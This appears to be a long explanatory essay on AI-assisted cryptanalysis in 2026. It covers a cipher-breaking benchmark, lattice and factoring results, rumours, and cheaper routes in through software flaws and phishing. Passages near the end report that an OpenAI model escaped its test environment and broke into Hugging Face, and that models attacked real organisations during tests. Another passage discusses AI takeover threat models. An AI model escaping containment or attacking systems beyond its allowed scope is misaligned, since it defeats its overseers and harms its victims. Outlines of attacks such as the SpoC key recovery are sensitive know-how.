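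For each scheme, a model gets the source code and two hours to write a program that breaks the scheme. A separate computer environment holds the secret keys and responds only to queries that a real attacker could make. The benchmark then runs the program against fresh keys. If the task is to tell two cases apart, guessing would be right half the time, so the program has to be right in at least 17 of 20 trials. A model gets two attempts at each task and passes if either succeeds.

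The first tier contains 49 schemes that people already know how to break in practice. The second contains 142 schemes. The team could find no practical attack on these, except for four whose known attacks were too slow for the first tier. Models attack each second-tier scheme at full strength and in three weakened versions. A third group, the challenge set, contains versions of AES and six other ciphers with so many rounds that the best published attacks are impractical to run.

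The team tested three Claude models, GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, and the open-weight model GLM-5.2, which anyone can download. The table gives the share of tasks each model solved.

| Tasks | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tier | 85.7% | 75.5% | 75.5% | 73.5% | 65.3% |
| Second tier, easy | 35.7% | 19.3% | 17.1% | 22.1% | 14.3% |
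| Second tier, medium | 23.6% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 13.6% | 9.3% |
| Second tier, hard | 16.9% | 8.5% | 7.7% | 7.0% | 8.5% |
| Second tier, full strength | 8.9% | 7.4% | 6.7% | 5.9% | 4.4% |

The high scores in the first tier are hard to interpret because the models may have read about the attacks during training. About 78 percent of each model's successes there exploited a flaw in the design, and the rest exploited errors in the designers' code. When the models failed, they had usually found the right weakness but ran out of time before they had a working program.

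Older models did far worse than Mythos 5, which broke 42 of the 49 schemes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke nine and Claude Haiku 4.5 broke none. With sixteen hours per task instead of two, Mythos 5 broke 47, including SIKE, which it defeated after almost nine hours with the published attack. In most of the cases where it succeeded only with the extra time, the model had found the weakness within two hours and needed the rest to build and run the attack.

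The full-strength results in the second tier are the most relevant to real cryptography, and they are less alarming than the percentages make them seem. Together, the five models broke 14 of the 142 schemes in their two-hour runs. Ten of the 14 had bugs in their code, and two had specifications that left out a necessary precaution. Only SpoC and KINDI had flaws in their design, so the models found new design flaws in about 1.4 percent of the schemes.

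### The flaws in SpoC and KINDI

Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently found the same attack on the 128-bit version of SpoC, a lightweight cipher that NIST considered but did not select in a contest that ended in 2023. The attack recovers the key with two requests. SpoC keeps a secret internal state, which it repeatedly scrambles with a procedure that anyone can run backwards. The 128-bit version skips the first scrambling when it has nothing to process. An attacker can ask for the encryption of an empty message and then of a message one block long, and combine the answers to learn the entire internal state. Running the procedure backwards then gives the key. Earlier attacks worked only on weakened versions of SpoC or needed large amounts of data.

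KINDI is a lattice scheme for exchanging keys that NIST also passed over. An attacker can often learn about a secret key by slightly altering an encrypted message and watching how the recipient reacts. The usual defence is for the recipient to decrypt the message, encrypt it again and reject it if the result differs from what arrived. KINDI's designers left out this check to save time, because they believed they had proved that no two encrypted messages lead to the same shared key. Mythos 5 found that the proof is flawed and that small alterations can leave the shared key unchanged. Its program recovers the secret key by observing which alterations do so.

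As far as Fluri and colleagues know, nobody had published either flaw. Both are easy to understand once someone points them out, and cryptographers had little reason to look for them after NIST dropped the schemes. Models may well find many more such flaws in the thousands of algorithms that few people have studied. That would help anyone who uses an obscure cipher, but such flaws are weak evidence about the security of AES or RSA.

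### Where the models got stuck

Most of the successes against weakened schemes used textbook methods, and they became rare as the schemes got stronger. At the hard level, Mythos 5 found real cryptanalytic attacks on roughly eight schemes, while the other four models each did so on about one. Some of the other successes exploited faults unrelated to the original designs, which the team accidentally introduced when it used Opus 4.8 to help weaken the schemes. Each model had eight or nine successes of this kind.

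AIMer is the best test of whether the models can come up with a new idea. It is a signature scheme that won a place in South Korea's post-quantum contest. In May 2026, after the training cutoffs of all the tested models, three cryptographers published an attack on the function at its core. The attacker sees the function's outputs for one secret under several public settings and has to recover the secret. A simple method needs about 109 settings. The cryptographers' main contribution was a more sophisticated method that works with as few as 11.

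The team tried this on six models, adding Claude Opus 4.7 to the original five. Four recovered the secret when given enough settings. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 did so with only 25, using a way of combining equations that isn't in the published paper. No model succeeded with 15 or 11 settings, and none found the more sophisticated method. Some moved toward it but got stuck on the problem that the cryptographers had invented it to solve.

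This fits what Green said about HAWK. In mid-2026 the models were very good at combining and improving known methods, but they had not matched specialists' best new ideas. The test covers only one scheme, and each run lasted hours, whereas Claude spent days on AES. It also provides little evidence about newer models. The team couldn't test GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 because their safeguards blocked the cryptanalysis tasks. By the end of November, Anthropic also had a lattice result that surprised at least one of the experts who reviewed it.

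## Whether AI's results reach algorithms in use

In July 2026 Anthropic's models beat a proposed signature scheme and some weakened ciphers. On 30 November the company published four papers on lattices, and this time the mathematics underlies algorithms already in use. An internal Claude research model produced the findings, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. The main finding is a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It is faster than earlier attacks on large enough problems, but far too slow to be practical at the sizes in use.

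### How ML-KEM's lattices get their structure

In plain Learning With Errors (LWE), the puzzle of slightly wrong equations that ML-KEM adapts, every equation has its own random coefficients, so 512 equations in 512 unknowns need a table of about 262,000 numbers. ML-KEM-512, the smallest version, divides its table into four blocks of 256 by 256 and generates each block from its first row. Each later row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last number moved to the front and its sign changed. In a block of four, for example, the row 3, 1, 4, 2 is followed by −2, 3, 1, 4 and then −4, −2, 3, 1. The whole table can therefore be described by 1,024 numbers, and computers can multiply by it quickly.

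The length of a row is the degree, n, and the number of blocks along each side of the table is the rank, k. Every version of ML-KEM has n = 256, with k = 2, 3 or 4. Cryptographers call the problem Ring-LWE when there is one block and Module-LWE when there are more. The number systems behind these blocks are called power-of-two cyclotomic rings. The blocks save a lot of space. A public key takes 800 bytes in ML-KEM-512, but about 9,600 in the smallest version of FrodoKEM, which uses unstructured lattices.

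The regular rows might also help an attacker, and some people had worried about this for years. In June, Bernstein argued on his cr.yp.to blog (2026) that attacks had already damaged ideal lattices, the kind with a single block, so badly that no expert would now recommend them as a foundation for security. He added that a well-known 2012 proof of Ring-LWE's hardness assumes that problems on ideal lattices are hard. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) recalled that he asked in 2022 why anyone would "dance on the ledge" when larger keys would have avoided the extra structure, and that he never got an answer that fully made sense to him.

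Yet the best practical attacks had never used the regularity, which the new algorithm exploits. Ryan explains that the earlier attacks treat a structured lattice as if it were a generic one of the same size.

### A method that wins only at enormous sizes

Anthropic's algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time when the rank stays fixed. The power of n grows, but only as fast as the logarithm of n, whereas in a polynomial method it is fixed. If the algorithm took exactly n^(log₂ n) steps, it would need 2^64 steps at n = 256, 2^100 at n = 1,024 and 2^400 when n is about a million. An exponential attack taking 2^(n/4) steps would also need 2^64 at n = 256, but it would need 2^256 at n = 1,024 and about 2^262,000 when n is about a million. Cryptographers had expected structured lattices to become harder at roughly this exponential rate, even for quantum computers.

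The rank makes the real formula much worse for the attacker. Leaving out minor factors, the Cryptography Incident Review Group gives the running time as n^(poly(k)·log n), where poly(k) is a fixed polynomial in the rank. If that polynomial were k⁴, for illustration, two blocks would make the exponent 16 times as large and raise the 2^64 above to 2^1024. Four blocks would make it 256 times as large and raise the cost to 2^16,384. ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach their higher security levels by adding blocks while keeping n at 256, which slows the new attack more than increasing n would.

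A faster method can also be useless because it always takes too many steps to run. Suppose an old attack takes 2^(n/4) steps and a new one takes 2^(900+√n). The new attack's number of steps grows far more slowly with n, but it is always more than 2^900.

| Size n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 2^128 | 2^923 |
| 1,024 | 2^256 | 2^932 |
| 3,850 | 2^962 | 2^962 |
| 10,000 | 2^2500 | 2^1000 |

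The new attack needs fewer steps than the old one only when n is above about 3,850. At that size both attacks need around 2^962 steps, so nobody could carry out either. The new method is a great theoretical improvement, but a user with a key of size 512 can ignore it.

CIRG's estimate puts the real algorithm in a similar position. The group used AI models to help optimise the attack and calculate how many operations it would need, and it made assumptions that favoured the attacker. Even so, it estimated that attacking the smallest versions, ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44, would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. The number 2^1000 has 302 digits, which explains the figure in some news reports, such as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). If every atom in the observable universe were a quantum computer that had performed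 a trillion operations a second since the Big Bang, together they would have completed only about 2^364 operations.

The best earlier attacks use sieving, which collects a vast number of arrows between lattice points and combines them to make shorter ones. *An Improved Quantum Algorithm for 3-Tuple Lattice Sieving* (Engelberts, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reduced the computation a quantum computer needs for part of this, but sieving still takes exponential time. ML-KEM's designers estimated that breaking ML-KEM-512 on an ordinary computer would take about 2^151 elementary steps. That is already far out of reach, and Anthropic's algorithm needs at least 2^849 times as many operations, each of which takes far more resources because it runs on quantum hardware.

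Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) estimates that the attack would take longer than the life of the galaxy. It would need billions of reliable qubits, according to Thoughtworks' *Anthropic's cryptography papers*, while the largest quantum computers today have a few thousand error-prone ones. A tiny part of such a machine would be enough to break RSA and elliptic curves.

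CIRG's figure covers only ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and some other structured schemes are built differently. For example, FN-DSA, the standard NIST is preparing based on Falcon, has a degree of 512 or 1,024. Ryan includes it among the algorithms whose strength cryptographers should reassess, although he sees no break in any of them.

Homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data without decrypting it, might be more exposed because it commonly uses a single block, the lowest possible rank, with a high degree of between 8,192 and 65,536. CIRG published no estimate of the computation needed to attack such systems. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, wrote after the release that "we desperately need" alternatives for this kind of cryptography, at least as a backup, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026).

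### Unstructured lattices and ordinary computers

Anthropic's other three papers made the company more confident in unstructured lattices. According to MeriTalk, the collection shows how solving one lattice problem helps to solve another, and refines estimates of how well existing techniques work. Links between problems can be reassuring, because if a fast solver for problem A would also give a fast solver for problem B, every failed attempt on B is evidence that A is hard too. Better estimates also help designers choose key sizes with less guesswork.

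The company also said that it had found no faster attack on unstructured lattices, with or without a quantum computer. For ordinary computers, it found no faster attack on any mainstream scheme that uses structured lattices. CIRG considers these findings meaningful evidence for the security of unstructured systems. The lack of a faster attack on ordinary computers also matters for ML-KEM, because an attack that runs on them could threaten connections immediately.

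Another line of AI research produced slightly better attacks for ordinary computers. In a footnote, CIRG mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. These attacks are slightly subexponential, so their running time grows a little more slowly than exponentially with the problem size n. An example of such a running time is 2^(n/log n). Its advantage over 2^(n/4) grows so gradually that constant factors can easily decide which method is faster at realistic sizes. CIRG didn't treat these attacks as a reason to stop using the standards, but the attacks deserve attention because they don't need a quantum computer.

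### How far the quantum attack could improve

In his first reaction, a post written hours before the papers came out, Aaronson said that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers, and that some of the main forms of post-quantum cryptography were "not really 'post-quantum' at all". He knew that the algorithm was impractical, but pointed out that people very often improve the constants in such algorithms.

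After the release, he added that the running time also grows exponentially with a polynomial in the rank. He now thought that the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone could improve this (Tsai, 2026, *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*). In the invented formula, making every operation a billion times faster would reduce 2^1024 only to 2^994, while replacing k⁴ with k would reduce it to 2^128. Ordinary tuning therefore won't bring the attack close to ML-KEM, but a better way of handling several blocks could bring it much closer in one step.

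CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon, but leaves open whether the improvements will make real systems easier to break. On this reading, the paper could be the first step towards a serious attack. Bart Preneel, a cryptographer at KU Leuven, thinks such an attack would take many more breakthroughs. Both views could be right, since later papers could improve the attack without reaching the sizes in use. Anthropic takes a position in between. It says that its attempts to extend the method to widely used schemes failed, and it calls the result "a limited signal" that people could find weaknesses in structured lattices in future.

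The quasi-polynomial method that Joux and his colleagues found in 2013 for one variety of the discrete logarithm problem is a useful precedent. Less than a year later, three other researchers used related techniques to break an example that its designers had rated at 128 bits, and cryptographers soon stopped trusting that whole variety. But more than a decade later, nobody has extended the method to the varieties in common use. A result of this kind can therefore quickly become practical against one variety of a problem without extending to the others. For Anthropic's algorithm, the important boundary is between one block and several.

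There is also some chance that the algorithm is wrong. Nobody can test it by running it, because the machines it needs don't exist. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that Ryan told the Wall Street Journal this makes such findings hard to verify. Quantum attacks on lattices have a poor record. In April 2024 Yilei Chen announced one that seemed to threaten a broad class of LWE problems, and other researchers found a fatal error in it about a week later. Daniel Simon's attempt in August 2026 also failed. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) explains that his algorithm discards information it would need later, so no better proof could have rescued it. Several CIRG members had Anthropic's results from 16 November, two weeks before publication. The group's assessment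 raised no objection to the mathematics but described the algorithm as Anthropic's claim.

### McEliece and its hidden code

If structured lattices fail, McEliece is one of the schemes people might turn to. It uses error-correcting codes, which add redundant bits to a message so that the recipient can correct errors. In the original design, the sender encodes a message with the recipient's public key and flips some of the bits. The recipient knows a hidden pattern in the code that makes the flipped bits easy to find. To everyone else the code should look random, and nobody knows a fast way to correct errors in a random code.

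An attacker can try to break the scheme by picking a set of positions at random and hoping that none of them contains an error. The smallest version of Classic McEliece has 64 errors among 3,488 bits, and the attacker needs 2,720 error-free positions, so the simplest form of this attack takes about 2^143 guesses. Cryptographers have refined the attack since the 1960s without greatly reducing the computation it needs, which is the main reason for McEliece's good reputation.

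The other way is to look for the hidden pattern in the public key. The AI-assisted attack of August 2026 appears to do this, though it still depends on an untested conjecture to get from the key to the messages. If the conjecture and the preliminary estimates are correct, the improvement is large enough to take some versions below the security levels NIST requires.

No one has broken a deployed McEliece key. The scheme is not a NIST standard, but Germany's federal cybersecurity agency recommends it, and the VPN provider Mullvad has combined it with ML-KEM, a lattice scheme. If the conjecture were true, ML-KEM would still protect users of the combination. HQC, the code-based backup that NIST selected, doesn't hide a special code in its public key, so an attack that only finds McEliece's hidden pattern would not work against HQC.

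### Three results about factoring

#### Google's proof about the sieve

Google Research published six AI-generated mathematics papers on 25 November, and headlines soon connected them with RSA. The number field sieve, developed around 1990, is the fastest known way for an ordinary computer to factor a large number. It collects many numbers that are easy to factor and multiplies some of them together to make perfect squares.

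A simpler method based on the same idea can factor 1,649. The square of 41 is 1,681, which is 32 more than 1,649, and the square of 43 is 1,849, which is 200 more. Neither 32 nor 200 is a perfect square, but their product is 6,400, or 80². So (41 × 43)² and 80² differ by a multiple of 1,649. Since 41 × 43 is 1,763, the attacker subtracts 80 to get 1,683 and finds the factor it shares with 1,649, which is 17. Dividing 1,649 by 17 gives the other factor, 97.

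The sieve does this on a huge scale, and its speed depends on how often suitable numbers turn up. Mathematicians had good reasons to expect enough of them, and had found enough in practice, but they couldn't prove there would be enough. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the hardware-wallet company Ledger, said that Google's papers supplied the proof without making the sieve any faster, according to BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026). Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026) instead reports a new factoring algorithm, which Aaronson considered an important theoretical result with no practical use for breaking encryption. Both descriptions could be right, because mathematicians sometimes have to modify a method before they can prove anything about it.

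For a 2,048-bit number, the best previously proved running time, from 1992, is about 2^146 steps, ignoring the smaller terms in the formula. The sieve's expected running time is about 2^117. So if Guillemet's account is correct, the proved running time improved by a factor of around half a billion, but the time needed to factor an actual key didn't change. Cryptographers already assumed the faster running time when they rated RSA-2048 at about 112 bits.

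#### RSA-896

In September, an Anthropic engineer factored an 896-bit (270-digit) challenge number with Claude's help. Accounts of Claude's part are second-hand. Barlark's *Scott Aaronson Is Virtually Certain. The Evidence Is Not Available* (2026), a satirical article written by an AI, relays an MIT Technology Review explainer, according to which the engineer used Claude to coordinate computing capacity and did not find a new algorithm.

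The sieve's usual formula implies that factoring RSA-896, the record, takes about seven times as much work as factoring RSA-250, an 829-bit number that researchers factored in 2020. The same formula implies that RSA-2048, which is the size of an ordinary key, would take about 35 billion times as much work as RSA-896. The chips that spent about ten days on RSA-896 would need close to a billion years for a 2,048-bit key.

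Old 1,024-bit keys are much easier to break. Breaking one would take only about 30 times as much work as breaking RSA-896, or roughly ten months on the same hardware. NIST stopped approving keys of this length for government use at the end of 2013, but some old equipment still relies on them. A company or government with a large data centre could probably break one without any new discovery by AI, if the key were valuable enough. AI helps by letting fewer specialists organise a computation that used to need an experienced team.

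#### A cheaper quantum attack on RSA-2048

On 23 November researchers also reported an AI-assisted reduction in the quantum resources needed to break RSA-2048. Such results affect RSA more directly than Google's proof does, because each reduction shrinks the quantum computer attackers would have to build to run Shor's algorithm.

Even a further tenfold reduction from the 2025 estimate of just under a million qubits would leave an attacker needing close to 100,000, and today's largest machines have only a few thousand error-prone ones. An attack that uses fewer qubits may also have to run for longer. These savings therefore put no RSA key at risk today. But people who have to keep data secret for decades should take them more seriously than the lattice algorithm, since an eavesdropper may already have recorded connections that used only RSA or elliptic curves for key exchange.

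### What Aaronson knew and what he had heard

Posts about secret AI breaks of RSA began in October, according to America 2.0's draft fact-checking page *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026). The rumour spread quickly after Aaronson's blog comment of 24 November. It mixed two claims that he held with very different degrees of confidence.

He was virtually certain that at least one of the laboratories had some major result in cryptography, because several people he considered reliable had told him so. The fast factoring method was only a rumour, and he warned that it might have been distorted as it spread. *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026) reports that he later asked people not to cite him as confirmation of it. According to Infobae, he also added a note that the result he was nearly certain of was a long way from fast factoring.

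Most people who repeated the comment dropped the distinction. CryptoPotato's *Scott Aaronson Is 'Virtually Certain' OpenAI or Anthropic Has Cryptography 'Bombshells'* reports that Guillemet said he had heard of three breakthroughs, one each in factoring, elliptic curves and Ring-LWE. But he doubted that anyone had a complete break. As of the evening of 25 November, The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) had found no public confirmation of a fast factoring method.

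Anthropic's lattice result is a better candidate for the source of at least part of the rumour than Google's papers, which some people by then thought had started it. Google's papers appeared a day after Aaronson's comment, and the rumour was about OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic had been showing its result to outsiders since the middle of the month, and the result matches the third item on Guillemet's list. A story about a fast quantum attack on the new encryption could easily have turned into one about a fast attack on the old encryption.

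On 26 November, *Nature* asked in a headline whether AI had just cracked internet encryption. Aaronson tried to calm fears the next day with his post about a theoretical advance that posed no imminent danger. The claim about RSA still reached Musk on 28 November.

The next day Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic who co-wrote the HAWK paper, posted a link to CIRG's new website without explanation. Readers took it as a sign that something terrible was coming. The Tech Portal reports that he then had to explain that the group was independent of Anthropic and that his post wasn't an announcement.

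The secret came out after Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive who knew about the research, posted a hash of the main paper's title on X so that he could later prove he had known it. But anyone can check a guess against a hash, and Michael DeBono used Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Fable to generate plausible titles until one matched. The title described a quantum algorithm for structured lattices and had nothing to do with factoring.

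Anthropic released the papers that evening. Nadim Kobeissi, an applied cryptographer who had seen an advance copy, had already said that he didn't believe the result affected Bitcoin or Ethereum as people currently use them. According to The Block, he later complained that the company had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left outsiders to reassure the public. Aaronson also couldn't see why Anthropic hadn't published the paper once the rumours started, given that the result posed no immediate threat. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* that official advice still favoured a fast move to post-quantum algorithms, and that Amazon, Apple and OpenAI joined the NSA in urging it.

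A laboratory had been holding back an important result in cryptanalysis, as rumoured, but by the first days of December no laboratory had published a fast way to factor large numbers or an attack on elliptic curves. On 30 November Aaronson still couldn't rule out the more dangerous rumours, though he said he had no specific information to support any of them and couldn't trace where they had come from.

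## Breaking the mathematics compared with cheaper attacks

Most thieves would have little use for a practical attack on RSA or elliptic curves, because they already have easier ways to get at data. Some people who worry about AI go further and think an AI able to break ciphers wouldn't need to.

### Bypassed, not penetrated

Adi Shamir, one of the three inventors of RSA, gave the classic form of this claim in his Turing Award lecture in June 2003. The last of his three laws of security was "Cryptography is typically bypassed, not penetrated". Financial Cryptography's *Turing Lecture by Adi Shamir* (2004) reproduces his slides and a press report. According to the report, he knew of no major security failure in which hackers had got in through heavy-duty cryptanalysis; they usually had much easier methods. He also predicted that AES would stay secure for the foreseeable future, that some public-key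 schemes and key sizes would fall within a few years, and that security outside cryptography would "remain a mess".

Threatpost's *‘Fully Secure Systems Don’t Exist’* reports that Shamir repeated the law at a later RSA Conference and dated it to a keynote he gave 30 years earlier. Threatpost's own example was the NSA, which probably employs more cryptographers than any other organisation. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked showed the agency trying to subvert cryptographic standards and get around web encryption instead of attacking the ciphers. After Anthropic's lattice papers came out, John Strand, who owns a security company, made the same point about AI. He told Infosecurity Magazine that attackers very rarely attack the cryptography, "even bad cryptography", and that AI's skill at finding mistakes in its implementation is a far greater immediate concern.

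Some of Shamir's evidence is out of date. He cited official figures for 2002, when American federal investigators encountered encryption in none of their wiretaps, and state and local investigators encountered it in 16 of about 1,300. Encryption never stopped them from getting their evidence. But these figures mostly show that few suspects used encryption, so investigators rarely had to bypass it. Today messaging apps and most websites encrypt by default.

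In at least one serious exception, a well-funded attacker used original cryptanalysis even though it had plenty of other ways into a computer. In 2012 researchers discovered Flame, spying software that had infected computers in Iran and other Middle Eastern countries. Its makers had found two inputs with the same fingerprint under MD5, an old hash function, and used them to forge a Microsoft certificate so that Flame could pass as a Windows update. Cryptographers had known for years that MD5 was weak, but Flame's makers used a version of the attack that nobody had published.

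### Why AI-risk scenarios leave out codebreaking

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists six abilities that could help an AI gain power. The list includes hacking, which Bostrom describes as finding and exploiting security flaws in computer systems, but not codebreaking. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could overpower people by sheer numbers, which wouldn't require superhuman mathematics.

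The reasoning behind these omissions is that an AI that could find a fast factoring method would also be very good at finding software flaws, planning and deceiving people. Those abilities would be enough for it to achieve any goal, so the factoring method would add nothing.

The events of 2026 support the first step. Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of ordinary software flaws months before it found the attack on HAWK. But an efficient factoring method would be a computer program, and once it leaked, people with no access to a leading model could run it. The second step depends on who the attacker is and what they want.

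### How attackers got in before 2026

Neither of two 2026 summaries of security incidents mentions cryptanalysis as a way in. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches in 145 countries, from roughly the year ending in autumn 2025. Where investigators knew how the attacker had got in, 31 percent of breaches began with a software flaw, 16 percent with phishing, 13 percent with stolen credentials such as passwords, and 6 percent with pretexting, in which the attacker invents a story to win someone's trust. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, summarises the 2025 investigations of Mandiant, Google's incident-response company. Software flaws accounted for 32 percent of its cases, phone calls for 11 percent and phishing emails for 6 percent.

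Many of these flaws were already known. Verizon found that organisations had completely fixed only 26 percent of the flaws on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to use, down from 38 percent a year earlier. The median time to fix one had risen from 32 days to 43. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the data predate the surge in AI bug-finding, so slow patching is a better explanation than AI for the growing share of breaches that start with a software flaw.

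The criminals in Verizon's data used AI mostly to do familiar things faster. Fewer than 2.5 percent of the AI-assisted malware observations involved techniques rare in existing malware. Kutscher similarly says Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

These statistics support Shamir's law less strongly than they seem to. They include only breaches that somebody noticed, and a spy who decrypts traffic copied from a cable leaves nothing on the victim's computers for investigators to find. Attackers also avoid cryptanalysis partly because it doesn't work against good algorithms, so their past choices may not show what they would do if it did.

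### Flaws in cryptographic code

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic asked the model to look for vulnerabilities in real programs, it found, among other vulnerabilities, mistakes in popular cryptographic libraries that would let an attacker forge certificates or decrypt communications. One affected wolfSSL, a library that billions of devices use. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says an attacker could have used the flaw to run a fake bank website that looked perfectly legitimate to the customer. The developers have since fixed the flaw.

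For a customer whose device ran the faulty version, this was as bad as a practical break of the signature algorithm, except that updating the library removed the danger.

The search was also fairly cheap. Carlini and colleagues ran the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000 in total. The runs produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old bug that let an outsider crash any machine running OpenBSD. The attack on HAWK cost about $100,000 and did not give anyone access to systems or data.

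Anthropic (2026) keeps a public tally of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. By 2 November, the models had flagged almost 38,000 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and judged 94.2 percent valid. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects to their maintainers, 3,225 of them without outside review. As far as Anthropic knew, the maintainers had fixed 629 of the reported flaws, or about 12 percent. The published flaws include one that let attackers bypass certificate checks in Botan, another cryptographic library, and a memory error in libgcrypt's code for ML-DSA, a post-quantum algorithm. Moving to post-quantum algorithms can introduce bugs like this one because it requires new code.

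Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, was suspicious of the earlier figures. He disputed the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, found it odd that developers had fixed almost none of them, and complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. Anthropic has since published details of dozens of flaws, which partly answers his criticism. It attributes the delay in fixing them to a shortage of people. In May it said that a serious bug took two weeks on average to fix, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

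### Breaking into simulated networks

An attacker who gets inside an organisation's network can often read unencrypted files and messages. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI can attack simulated company networks. One of its early tests, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines with weak defences. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and a later version succeeded in six of ten.

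AISI then spent five months building a much harder network called Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has strong security controls, and its builders didn't deliberately leave a way in. Models had to take administrative control of the research computers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to manage it.

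Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. According to the article, the models drew on knowledge of cryptography, protocols and operating systems, so some codebreaking skills evidently also help in getting around a cipher.

The test was easier than a real attack in important ways. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. Automated software protected the machines, but no person or AI was watching for intruders, and one standard Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended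 organisation or evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that the agency's deputy technology chief also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

### AI agents in real networks

AI has also broken into real networks. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) lists three cases. In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported a large espionage campaign that attackers had run almost entirely with AI. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August suspected Chinese attackers reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country. The Hugging Face intrusion is not in doubt, but Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services to the American government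 and argues that the country should invest more in them, so its conclusion that AI has crossed a critical threshold deserves some caution.

Muncaster (2026) reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that Anthropic and OpenAI models had attacked "real people and organizations" during AISI's tests. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that, as of December, separate AI-assisted attacks had recently hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Neither source mentions attackers breaking an encryption algorithm.

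### Deceiving people

An attacker can also persuade someone to hand over a password or send money. In 2024 Fredrik Heiding and colleagues tested this on 101 volunteers. AI systems researched the volunteers and wrote them personalised emails, and 54 percent of the recipients clicked the link. The click rate was the same for emails written by human experts and 12 percent for generic junk mail. Early that year an employee of the engineering company Arup paid out about $25 million after a video call in which criminals used AI to imitate his colleagues.

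In a small set of simulated phishing campaigns, Verizon found that the median success rate was 40 percent higher for voice calls and text messages than for email. But neither Verizon nor Mandiant says in its summary how many of the real callers used AI, so the growth in phone scams is only weak evidence about how persuasive AI is.

AI can also help the victim. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. The attack illustrates Shamir's law, because the criminal could send email as the customer without breaking the encryption that protected it.

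### What a mathematical break would add

Easier attacks are enough for many purposes, but breaking a key exchange would let an attacker do things that most of those attacks don't allow.

An attack that breaks the mathematics could be passive. The attacker would need a copy of the encrypted traffic, perhaps from a cable, a satellite link or a telecoms company, and could then do all the work on their own computers. The victim's machines would behave normally, and no log would record an intrusion.

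A mathematical attack would also work on old traffic. A browser and a bank's server delete the secret numbers behind their shared key after each connection, so someone who breaks into the bank next year and steals its long-term signing key can't use it to decrypt a connection recorded today. Cryptographers call this forward secrecy. A mathematical attack gets around it by working out the deleted numbers from the values that the two machines exchanged in public.

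One mathematical break could expose many people at once. In 2015 David Adrian and colleagues studied the older form of Diffie–Hellman key exchange, in which many servers shared the same few large primes. An attacker could do one enormous calculation for a prime, then break each connection that used it with fairly little extra computation. The researchers estimated that a government could afford the calculation for a 1,024-bit prime, and that doing it for one common prime would allow passive decryption of connections to about two thirds of VPN servers. To read the same traffic by hacking, an intruder would have to break into those servers or their users' computers one by one.

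This advantage depends on how much computing it takes to break each key. If a laptop could break a key in a second, the main limit would be how much traffic the attacker could copy. An attack that needed far more computing would force them to choose targets carefully. Schneier credits cryptography with preventing some forms of mass surveillance, and an attack that needed little computing per key would remove that protection.

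Finally, a break would be hard to repair because replacing a widely used algorithm takes years and no replacement can protect traffic that somebody has already recorded.

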